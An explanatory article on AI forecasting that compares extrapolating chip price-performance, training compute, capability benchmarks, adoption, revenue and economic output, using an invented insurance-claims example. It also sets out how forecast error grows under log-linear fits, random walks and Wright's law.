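# Choosing which trend to extrapolate when forecasting AI, from chip prices to everyday use

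## The quantities that AI forecasts extrapolate

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually rest on trend extrapolation. A forecaster takes a quantity measured over several years, fits a line to the measurements and extends the line until it reaches a level that matters. Forecasters can choose from many quantities, from the price of chips to the revenue of companies that sell AI services. These quantities change at very different rates, so the choice among them can move a forecast by decades.

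The forecast date for AI handling insurance claims depends on which quantity the forecaster extrapolates. An office worker who handles claims reads the customer's letter, checks the policy, asks for missing papers and approves or refuses the payment. Suppose that a model able to do this work needs a thousand times the computation used to train the largest models of late 2026. (The factor is invented; nobody knows the real one.) The computation used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that pace the thousandfold increase arrives in early 2031. If budgets and training times stop growing and only the chips improve, at their pace of the last few years, it arrives in 2044. A forecaster could instead extrapolate the length of the tasks that AI completes in tests, or the number of insurers that have bought an AI system, and would get other dates.

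Published forecasts also vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The central estimates from models built on computing trends fall in the 2030s. In the large survey of AI researchers that the review cites, the median forecast is 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The later date concerns deployment as well as capability, though the wording of such questions alone can shift the answers by ten years or more.

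The quantities form a causal chain. Cheaper chips and bigger budgets allow larger training runs. Larger runs and better methods produce models that do better on tests, and some of that ability turns into useful work for the people and firms that adopt the models. These users pay for that work, and eventually the economy's output changes. A forecaster can extend a trend at any point in the chain, but the calculations are much more reliable near the beginning than near the end.

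### Chips, money and computation

A modern AI model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, thousands of specialised chips run data through the model for weeks or months and adjust the parameters a little at a time. Each arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point is called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. "Compute" is the amount of this arithmetic that a job requires or that a set of chips can do.

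Chip price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar of chip buys, adjusted for inflation. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the most widely used figures in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that tracks the inputs and results of AI development. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the combined rated speed of the AI chips sold by the dollars buyers spent on them. The result is the speed that the average dollar bought, which is lower than the speed per dollar of the best-value chip on the market.

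Spending is harder to define because it can mean the chips a company buys, the data centres around them, the computing it rents, or the cost of training one model. Epoch AI estimates total AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* collects estimates of individual companies' costs and earnings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of a developer's computing goes into experiments or answering users' requests (inference), so extrapolating total spending is not the same as extrapolating the cost of a training run.

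Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training one model. Forecasters mostly care about frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date. Epoch AI estimates training compute from what developers disclose about their hardware, their training times and their models. The quantity follows from the ones before it by multiplication:

training compute = spending on chips × speed per dollar × training time × share of rated speed achieved

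By Epoch AI's figures, a dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought an average of about 8.75 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format in training. A billion dollars of chips, not counting servers, buildings or electricity, would therefore have a rated speed of 8.75 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second. Running at that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Chips in real training runs spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another; if they reach 40% of their rated speed, the total is about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

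When one quantity is the product of others, its yearly growth factor is the product of theirs. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.49. The product is 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth it measures in training compute. (If the cost of a run means the cost of the chip time it uses, the 3.5 already includes the effect of longer training, which should not be counted again.) The match is partly luck, since the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020, but the calculation still shows that spending contributes more to the growth than price-performance does. Going back to 2010, Epoch AI finds that training compute grew 4.4 times a year, mostly because of spending and to a lesser extent because of better hardware. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the largest contribution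 since 2018 has probably been the number of chips in a training cluster. A forecast that extrapolates training compute is therefore largely a forecast of how much money companies will keep finding for training.

Developers also learn to do more with the same compute. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute they need to reach a fixed level of performance. If the best method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to reach a certain test score one year and half that the next, algorithmic efficiency has doubled. Invoices and specification sheets don't list this quantity, so researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere infer it by comparing models from different years. Their estimates depend on which models and tests they compare.

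Effective compute puts the two together:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year

Suppose that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, a figure chosen only for the example. With training compute growing fivefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. A model trained today would then count as having three times the effective compute of one trained on the same number of FLOP a year earlier. Forecasters like the measure because it combines the effects of money, hardware and ideas in one number, but any error in the efficiency estimate carries over fully into that number.

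### Growth rates, doubling times and logarithmic scales

A quantity grows linearly if it gains the same amount every year, and exponentially if the same factor multiplies it every year. Most of the early quantities in the chain have grown roughly exponentially. If a quantity starts at N₀ and grows by a factor g each year, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × gᵗ

The doubling time T is the time at which the multiplier equals 2. Setting gᵀ = 2 and taking logarithms of both sides gives

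T = ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. For training compute g is 5 and ln 5 is 1.609, so T is 0.693 / 1.609 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. For chip price-performance g is 1.49 and ln 1.49 is 0.399, so T is 0.693 / 0.399 = 1.7 years.

The difference between those two yearly rates compounds. Over five years, growth of 1.49 times a year multiplies a quantity by about 7, while growth of 5 times a year multiplies it by more than 3,000. The dates for the insurance claims follow from the time a thousandfold increase takes, which is ln 1000 / ln g years, where g is the yearly growth factor. That is 4.3 years at the faster rate and 17.3 at the slower one.

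On an ordinary chart, an exponential curve looks flat for years and then rises steeply, so forecasters plot such series on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, usually ten. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time. A factor of ten is an order of magnitude, which Epoch AI abbreviates to OOM. Training compute grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year and price-performance by 0.17. Because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, the slope for effective compute on such a chart is the slope for training compute plus the slope for algorithmic efficiency.

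### From test results to the economy

Benchmark scores, the next quantity after effective compute, are measured in different units. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, on which researchers compare models. Once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, the benchmark is saturated and no longer separates them. To follow progress for longer than one benchmark lasts, Epoch AI combines many of them into a capability index, a single number for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports ECI scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 166 for the leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best score has been rising by a steady number of points a year, so it has no natural doubling time, and a gain of two points does not by itself translate into some number of insurance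 claims.

Time horizon uses a more familiar unit, human working time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a set of measurements by the AI evaluation organisation METR, defines it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon has even odds on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may finish in minutes. METR estimates the figure mainly from software tasks, and in May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

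Useful work has no standard unit. One candidate is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a person's or an organisation's work, and another is a comparison with an employee. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's office. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two at the top of its capability index. Measuring uplift inside an AI developer requires its cooperation. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave outside evaluators extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative.

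The assessment still changed forecasts. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used that estimate in forecasting when an AI would be so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, the most bullish team member gave even odds of this happening before 2029. By November, every member thought it would probably happen during 2027.

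Adoption has two measures, which forecasters often confuse. The adoption rate is the share of people or firms that use AI at all, under some stated definition. Intensity of use is how much the adopters use it, for example in hours a week. An insurer where one clerk uses a chatbot to tidy a letter may count the same in an adoption rate as one where AI settles every claim. Statistical offices and private pollsters measure adoption by survey, while other researchers count traces of use, such as acknowledgements in papers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has an example of each measure. The share of new mathematics papers that acknowledge AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, although only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. OpenAI's researchers had adopted AI long before, but the value of their use of coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their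 own) was doubling roughly every month. Diffusion is the wider process by which a capability spreads from its first holder to many users and into routine work.

Revenue is what users pay. AI companies usually quote run-rate revenue, the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, and Epoch AI compiles these figures from company statements and press reports. In early 2026 Epoch AI found that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown tenfold a year since it first reached $1 billion, slowing to sevenfold a year from July 2025. OpenAI's had grown 3.4-fold a year since the same milestone. Revenue is useful to track because customers pay only for something they value. But it depends on the number of customers, how much each uses and the price, so a price cut that doubles use can leave revenue unchanged. The last quantity, economic effect, is the change AI causes in output, productivity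 or employment. Statistical offices measure those totals, but separating AI's share from other causes requires a further estimate.

No agreed formula connects these later quantities the way multiplication connects spending to training compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to forecast when coding would be automated at a leading AI company. They had relied on time horizon, but concluded that nobody knows which horizon would correspond to that event, or whether any finite one would. They added methods based on uplift and revenue, and came to prefer uplift. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on work inside their own companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41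 times as long as Google's. Naam converted the benchmark figures from index points to hours, so the exact ratios are somewhat doubtful, but a better conversion would have to be very different to close gaps of that size.

Recent growth rates for the quantities in the chain are as follows.

| Quantity | Growth | Doubling time | Period or date of measurement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip price-performance | 1.49× a year (90% interval 1.36–1.66×) | 1.7 years | First quarter of 2023 to fourth quarter of 2025 | Epoch AI |
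| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× a year | 9 months | Since 2024; updated November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× a year | 6 months | Published November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× a year | 7.6 months | Published November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× a year | 6.6 months | Updated November 2026 | Epoch AI |
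| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× a year (90% interval 4–6×) | 5.2 months | Since 2020; updated November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year | None (linear) | Since September 2024; updated November 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Mathematics preprints acknowledging AI | From 4% to 25% | Not applicable | April to August 2026 | Epoch AI |
| Coding-agent use by OpenAI researchers, at list prices | Not annualised | About 1 month | Published October 2026 | Epoch AI |
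| Anthropic's run-rate revenue | 7× a year | 4.3 months | July 2025 to early 2026 | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI's run-rate revenue | 3.4× a year | 6.8 months | From $1 billion a year to early 2026 | Epoch AI |

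## Deciding which event to forecast and which trend bears on it

"AI will be able to handle insurance claims by 2030" can mean at least five things. It can mean that a laboratory has a model that does the work, perhaps months before anyone outside hears of it; that the public can buy such a system; that anyone can run one cheaply on their own hardware; that most suitable organisations use one routinely; or that an effect appears in official statistics, such as a fall in the number of claims handlers. These events can be years apart, so a forecaster has to pick one before picking a trend.

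Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: capability, deployment and societal transformation. They point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Deployment should be split further, because a developer can withdraw a system that it sells but can't recall one that already runs on other people's computers. A single forecaster will also give different dates for different events. In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation between the researchers Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, Barnett's median for AI capable of producing a given level of economic growth is 10 to 15 years away, or even less, while his median for the growth itself is later.

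### One claim as five questions

A forecast question needs a resolution rule, which states what evidence will settle it. Suppose independent examiners draw 1,000 closed motor and household claims from several insurers' files and keep them unpublished. Experienced handlers grade the decisions without knowing who made them, and a system passes if it makes no more mistakes than the insurers' own staff did. The claim about 2030 then becomes five questions. (The test and all the thresholds are invented.)

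| Event | Question, for the end of 2030 | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory has the capability | Has any developer's model passed the test, at any cost? | A report by examiners with access to unreleased models |
| The public can buy it | Can any US insurer buy a system that passes? | A public offer, and a pass by the version on sale |
| Anyone can run it cheaply | Does an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) pass on hardware costing under $10,000? | A pass by the downloaded model on such hardware |
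| Most suitable organisations use it routinely | Do more than half of US insurers with at least 100 claims staff settle most such claims without human review? | A representative survey of those insurers |
| An effect shows in official statistics | Is employment of claims adjusters, examiners and investigators at least 20% below its 2025 level? | The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for May 2030 |

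Small differences in a rule can change which event it describes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) counted a capability as achieved only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as people. A model that handled claims perfectly for $500 each would fail that rule and pass the first rule in the table. The employment question has a different weakness because it doesn't specify a cause. Insurers might move the work abroad, or AI might make claims so cheap to process that insurers keep their staff and process more of them.

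Metaculus, a platform that pools many people's forecasts, has split the subject in a similar way. Its *Labor Automation Tournament* has 93 questions on employment, wages, AI adoption and education, and its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data to measure employment by occupation. On 5 December 2026, the median forecast put the number of US software developers in 2030 at 6.7% below its 2025 level, with the middle half of the distribution running from a 22% fall to a 5% rise. The median forecast for the share of US workers using AI daily in 2030 was 52%, up from 15% in May 2026. Forecasters there therefore expect daily use to more than triple while employment in one of the occupations most exposed to AI shrinks only modestly.

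### Tests for a candidate trend

The most important test is causal closeness, or how few uncertain steps lie between the trend and the event. More training compute leads fairly directly to a more capable model in a laboratory. It leads to fewer claims handlers only if a developer releases the model, insurers buy it, regulators tolerate automatic refusals, and managers stop replacing people who leave. The forecaster also needs a reason to expect the trend to continue. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* gives the example of fast-growing companies such as Tesla. If a few good years are extrapolated far enough, the company eventually makes up the whole world economy. Nobody believes that forecast, because people understand what would stop the growth.

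A trend that measures something other than the event is still usable if the gap between them is constant. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) suggests that the messiness of real work may cut the length of task a model can manage by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is eight. If task length doubles every seven months, roughly METR's rate for 2019 to 2025, models will reach any given task length on real work three doublings, or 21 months, later than on the tests, with the same rate of growth. But the fixed factor is a conjecture, and if the factor grows over time, the delay will grow too.

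A trend's length and steadiness matter because a short series can't show how often its growth rate changes. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute go back to 2010, while surveys of daily AI use at work cover only a few years. But a steady trend can depend on something else staying steady. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* notes that a chart of capability against calendar time leaves out the rapid growth in compute, staff, data and investment. If investment levelled off, the capability line could bend after years of being straight.

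The quality of measurement also matters. Estimates of training compute depend on many details that developers keep secret. Surveys of use depend on whether people recognise AI when they use it, and some forecasters on Metaculus suspect that respondents count chatbots but forget the AI inside their other software. Definitions also differ. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cites US Census Bureau data showing AI implementation below 10% in most sectors. For the same month, Metaculus gives 15% of workers using AI daily. These figures don't contradict each other, because the Census Bureau surveys businesses rather than workers, but combining them into one series would show growth that never happened.

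A forecaster should also ask whether developers optimise for the measure, as they do for benchmark scores, because the score can then rise faster than the ability it is meant to measure. Some measures have a ceiling, such as the share of workers who use AI daily, which cannot exceed 100%, so a straight line through the early figures must eventually fail. The Metaculus medians imply that growth in this share will slow from eight or nine percentage points a year until 2030 to three a year after that, reaching 67% in 2035.

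The remaining test is whether anyone knows the value a trend must reach for the event to occur. The question sets that value for routine use at half of the insurers, but nobody knows how many operations it takes to train an AI system to handle claims competently. An error in guessing the value shifts the date more when the trend grows slowly. If the true requirement is a hundred times the forecaster's guess, the event comes 2.9 years later than forecast on the trend in training compute and 11.5 years later on the slower trend in chip price-performance.

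Inputs and adoption data have nearly opposite faults. Training compute grows steadily, has a long record and has no ceiling at 100%, but it is remote from insurers' habits and even more remote from employment figures. The adoption rate is close to the event of routine use, and the forecasting question sets its threshold, but its record is short and its definitions shift. It also gives little information about what a laboratory can do, because insurers can adopt only products that have already been released. Forecasters should usually give closeness and a known threshold more weight than steadiness. They can allow for a jumpy series by widening the range of dates, but if they extrapolate a smooth trend in the wrong quantity, they get a narrow range of dates for a different event.

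### Compute, task difficulty or economic output

One of the older ways to forecast when human-level AI will arrive is to extrapolate computing power until it matches the human brain. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second, applied Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) and arrived at 2029. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report *Biological Anchors* gave a median of around 2050. Sarma and colleagues cite analyses that update such models with newer trend data and get central estimates of around 2030.

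The argument for this method is that compute can be measured and has been shown to improve models, in a relation that has held over several orders of magnitude. A 1999 forecast that pointed to the late 2020s also looks much more sensible now than it did for most of the years in between. The method's weak point is the threshold, because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by orders of magnitude and nobody has shown that matching it is enough.

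Compute extrapolation also doesn't describe the transition between AI that matters little, well before the threshold, and AI that can do almost any mental work, well after it. Of the five events, it gives a date for the laboratory result and, combined with the trend in chip prices, a rough date for when the AI becomes cheap to run. It doesn't predict whether a developer will release a model, whether an insurer will buy it or how many claims handlers will be employed. Tom Davidson's 2023 model fills part of the gap by including how AI speeds up AI research, and it suggests that the passage from slightly useful AI to fully automated research may take only a few years. That transition happens inside AI laboratories, and some extrapolators use AI companies' revenue to track the one outside them.

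Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, criticizes a different habit, assuming that future AI will be a better version of present AI. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated which jobs computers could take over, and expected computers to do well where a programmer could write down rules for every contingency. Deep learning, in which a model learns from data without such rules, then became the dominant method in the field. In the late 2010s economists described AI as a cheap way of making predictions, shortly before it began writing essays and programs. A 2016 table of AI's important abilities by the AI researcher Andrew Ng omitted programming, mathematics and question answering.

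The same objection applies to the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 0.7% to output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, language models could affect about 20% of tasks by wage bill, and automation would be profitable for 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Labour costs on these tasks fall by 30%, and labour is about half of total cost, so the tasks become 15% cheaper. That is a productivity gain of 1/0.85 − 1, or 17.6%. Multiplying it by 4.6% gives 0.8%, near Acemoglu's figure. The arithmetic is sound, but the 20% and 23% reflect the AI of the early 2020s. If AI could affect 60% of tasks and automation were profitable for 80% of those (both figures invented), the calculation would give more than 8%.

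Erdil proposes starting from what a task requires, using the brain as proof that four resources are enough. The first is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run the system. The second is 10²⁴ FLOP to train it, which is the same speed sustained for a billion seconds, or about 30 years of a person's life. The third is as much data as a person takes in while learning. The fourth is a learning algorithm that fits in 100 megabytes, the limit set by the genome, and takes less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP of evolutionary search to find. By early 2025, developers had the first three for most tasks and lacked only the algorithm.

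To estimate the probability of finding it by 2030, Erdil assumes that the search is equally likely to require any order of magnitude of compute between what has been used so far (10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP) and 10⁴⁵. A thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of the 15 orders of magnitude above 10³⁰, which gives 20%. Erdil halves this to allow for possible errors in the model, then argues that the true figure should be well above 10%, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. The result depends heavily on the upper bound, which comes from thermodynamic limits on evolution and may be far too high. With a bound of 10³⁶, the same method would give 50%.

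Reasoning from resources is most useful for work that AI can't yet do at all. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often better at predicting the rate of progress once AI has some minimal competence. Models can already read a letter and compare it with a policy, so a robot that inspects a flooded cellar is a better candidate for this approach. Erdil's figures also bear on whether such a robot's AI would be cheap to run, but not on whether insurers would use it. At Epoch AI's average price for late 2025, chips with a rated speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second cost about $11,400, so cost might not be an obstacle for long once somebody found the right algorithm.

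Economists mostly start at the other end of the chain, with output and productivity. The best argument for this is that these figures already include the effects of every delay and bottleneck, even those nobody has identified. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026, 69 economists gave on average a 61% probability to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet their median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year, against 2.4% in the five years to 2025. Even for the rapid scenario, in which AI is better than any paralegal or clerical worker, their median forecast was 3.3%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives their reasons: electrification and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and an ageing population holds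 growth back.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement to "weak links", the steps in production that delay all the others. A paper by the growth economists Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti relies on them to project output only 4% higher by 2040. If AI takes over half the hours an insurer's staff spend on each claim, the same staff can settle at most twice as many claims, however fast the AI is. If it takes over 90%, they can settle at most ten times as many. The main question is therefore whether people must still do some necessary step, such as visiting the damaged house or providing a legally required signature. Erdil's criticism of Acemoglu doesn't refute this argument, though it does suggest that people will have fewer such steps to do.

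To test whether economists simply expect weaker AI, Karger and colleagues divided up the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth around 2030. Disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario made up 16.1% of it, and disagreement about which scenario would happen only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was each forecaster's own uncertainty. Two economists may have imagined different AI capabilities under the label "rapid", which would inflate the first figure, and the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled answers towards them. Still, the gap between the two figures is wide enough to suggest that better capability forecasts alone would not settle the disagreement about growth.

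Some of the dispute is about when the evidence will arrive. AI Frontiers proposes watching wages by occupation, adoption in regulated sectors and patents per researcher. In May 2026 it judged that the sceptics were ahead on such measures. It adds that forecasts of explosive growth concern later years, so statistics that show little change now don't refute them. These statistics also don't show that a laboratory lacks a model able to settle claims.

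For the employment question, past declines in other occupations are more informative than any AI trend. A forecaster on Metaculus notes that the number of photographic process workers in the US took five years, from 2010 to 2015, to fall by half, a decline of about 13% a year, even though technology had already made the job nearly obsolete. At that pace, claims handling would take about 19 months to lose a fifth of its workers, so the decline would have to begin by about October 2028 to show in the May 2030 figures.

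## Fitting a trend and stating its error

If chips are the only thing that improves, the thousandfold increase in training compute for the claims model arrives in 2044. That date depends on a single growth rate, which Epoch AI measured over less than three years, so a forecaster who gives the date should also state how far off it may be. Researchers have tested how far such forecasts miss by using the records of older technologies, many of which improved roughly exponentially for decades.

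### A straight line or a random walk

The usual method is the log-linear fit, which finds the straight line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the logarithms of the measurements. In an invented example, an insurer paid an AI service $1.00 to read a claim file in 2021, then 60, 45, 20, 14 and 12 cents over the next five years. The fitted line falls by 36% a year and reaches 10 cents in 2026, so the forecast for 2027 is 6.4 cents.

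This method treats the gap between 10 and 12 cents in 2026 as a passing disturbance. But if the price is high because the service moved to a costlier model, it will probably stay high. A random walk with drift allows for that:

log value next year = log value this year + mean growth + shock

In a random walk with drift, a shock shifts the starting point for every later year. The drift is the average yearly change in the logarithm, which depends only on the first and last measurements because the values in between cancel out. For the claim files it is (ln 0.12 − ln 1.00) / 5 = −0.424, a fall of 35% a year. Starting from the actual price of 12 cents, the forecast for 2027 is 7.9 cents. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) found that the random walk forecast technology costs more accurately on average than the fitted line, especially at short horizons.

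### How the error grows

Let K be the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ the number of years ahead, and m the number of yearly changes in the record (so the record has m + 1 years of data). The forecast goes wrong because new shocks arrive and because the estimated drift isn't quite the true one:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + sum of the next τ shocks

If the shocks are independent, their variances add up, and τ of them contribute τK². The estimated drift is an average of m changes, so its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the error in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m. That error comes from past shocks, which are independent of future ones, so the two contributions add:

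error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Future shocks contribute more to the forecast error than the error in the drift does, as long as the horizon is shorter than the record. At longer horizons, the error in the drift contributes more, and it grows faster.

| Yearly changes in the record (m) | τ + τ²/m at 1 year | At 5 years | At 10 years | Extra factor if K is estimated too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 13.3 | 43.3 | No finite value |
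| 10 | 1.1 | 7.5 | 20 | 1.29 |
| 30 | 1.03 | 5.8 | 13.3 | 1.07 |

The last column is included because a forecaster seldom knows K and has to estimate it from the same few changes, which may vary less than the process usually does. In Farmer and Lafond's exact formula, estimating K multiplies the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by (m − 1)/(m − 3). With three changes (m = 3) this factor has no finite value, so the 13.3 in the table holds only for a forecaster who knows K from another source.

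For the claim files, K is 0.25. For a forecast five years ahead, with m = 5, the bracket is 10 and the extra factor is 2, so the standard error is 0.25 × √20, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms, which is a factor of about three. The central forecast for 2031 is 1.4 cents, with a range of about 0.5 to 4.4 cents at one standard error either way.

### Testing the formula on past technologies

Farmer and Lafond collected yearly cost data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, solar modules, DNA sequencing, polystyrene, beer and milk. Each series covers between 8 and 79 years. They then made hindcasts, which are forecasts from a past date using only the data available then. For each possible starting year, they used the latest five yearly changes to forecast costs in every later year of the series, then compared the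 forecasts with the actual costs. This gave 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it predicts. This is probably because shocks aren't independent, since years of fast improvement tend to come together, as do slow ones. Adding one parameter to allow for this, with the same value for all technologies, made the predicted errors match the actual ones well at nearly every horizon.

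The test somewhat overstates how well extrapolation would work in real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond chose 53 of the 66 technologies by looking at each full series, while a forecaster at the time couldn't have known which would keep getting cheaper. One of the 13 they dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. People choose AI trends in much the same way, by picking ones that have been rising. Still, expert judgement has often been less accurate than extrapolation. For several decades, forecasts of nuclear power costs in the US were too low by a factor of about three. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* cites a 2021 comparison by Meng and colleagues in which extrapolated cost curves for energy technologies were more accurate than experts' estimates.

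When a series is too short to give a reliable estimate of its volatility, K, we can estimate it from the 53 technologies. Those that improved faster were also more erratic, and a straight-line fit gives K as 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly improvement in natural logarithms. AI chips improve by 0.40 a year on that scale, so their K would be about 0.32. With three years of data, the central forecast is that price-performance will improve 7.3-fold over the next five years, with a range of 2.3-fold to 24-fold at one standard error either way.

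The forecast date for the thousandfold increase is 2044, 17 years ahead. At that distance the standard error equals almost nine years of progress, so one standard error either side gives a range from about 2035 to 2053. If the squared error is twice as large, as in the hindcasts, the standard error is twelve years. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate would by itself give 2040 to 2049. That range is narrower, even at 90%, because it covers only the uncertainty in the measured growth rate and leaves out future shocks. Chips may be steadier than other technologies that improve as fast, in which case the 2035 to 2053 range is too wide. Measuring more often wouldn't narrow it much, because quarterly data improve the estimate of the volatility, while the estimate of the drift depends on how many years the record spans.

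### Moore's law and Wright's law

These methods extrapolate over calendar time. In technology forecasting, "Moore's law" means any steady exponential improvement over time, not just in transistors. Wright's law, from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture, instead relates cost to cumulative production. Each time the total number ever made doubles, the unit cost falls by the same percentage.

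*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used hindcasts to compare six such laws on 62 technologies, with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. The two give nearly the same forecasts when production grows exponentially, as it did for almost every technology in the data.

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) reports that the logarithm of the cost of solar modules fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio, 0.38, is the exponent in Wright's law, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%. As long as cumulative production keeps growing at that rate, both Wright's law and Moore's law predict that modules will get about 11% cheaper each year. If the growth rate halved,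 Wright's law would predict a fall of about 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%.

Ordinary data rarely show whether Wright's law or a time trend is right. Cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years, so it looks much like a time trend. Tests of Wright's law also usually treat future production as known, but a forecaster has to predict it. The error in that prediction could easily cancel the small advantage that Nagy and colleagues found for Wright's law.

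The Second World War came closer to an experiment, because battlefield needs drove production up and then down again. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses 152 monthly series on labour productivity in making ships, aircraft and vehicles, along with cost changes for more than 500 military products. Ford's output of one armoured car peaked in September 1943 and had dropped sharply by the following spring, but labour hours per car kept falling. Overall, production experience and the passage of time each explained about half of the fall in costs, though the split varied a lot between products.

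The 2044 date assumes that chips keep improving at the same pace after budgets stop growing, as Moore's law predicts. Under Wright's law, flat budgets would also slow chip improvement. If half of that improvement depends on growing production, as it did for the wartime products, and that half disappeared, the thousandfold increase would take 35 years and arrive around 2061. Tanks and bombers are a weak guide to chips, and production experience would still grow a little under flat budgets, so 2061 is closer to an outer limit than to a forecast.

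Wright's law also does not specify whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of equipment for making hydrogen from water, gets materially different cost forecasts from the same learning rate, depending on how far experience spreads between regions and between variants of the technology. For AI chips, a forecaster would have to decide whether one manufacturer learns from another's output.

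### Start date, frontier and breaks

The start date can matter more than the method. With the claim files, a forecaster who starts in 2024 instead of 2021 finds a fall of 23% a year instead of 35%, and the forecast for 2031 rises from 1.4 cents to 3.3. Farmer and Lafond tried windows of different lengths and found that errors shrank as the window grew, up to 16 yearly changes, the longest window they could test on a good number of technologies. This supports using the whole record unless something outside the series, such as a new production method or a change in what the data measure, justifies cutting it. Publishing the forecast for several start dates is also worthwhile.

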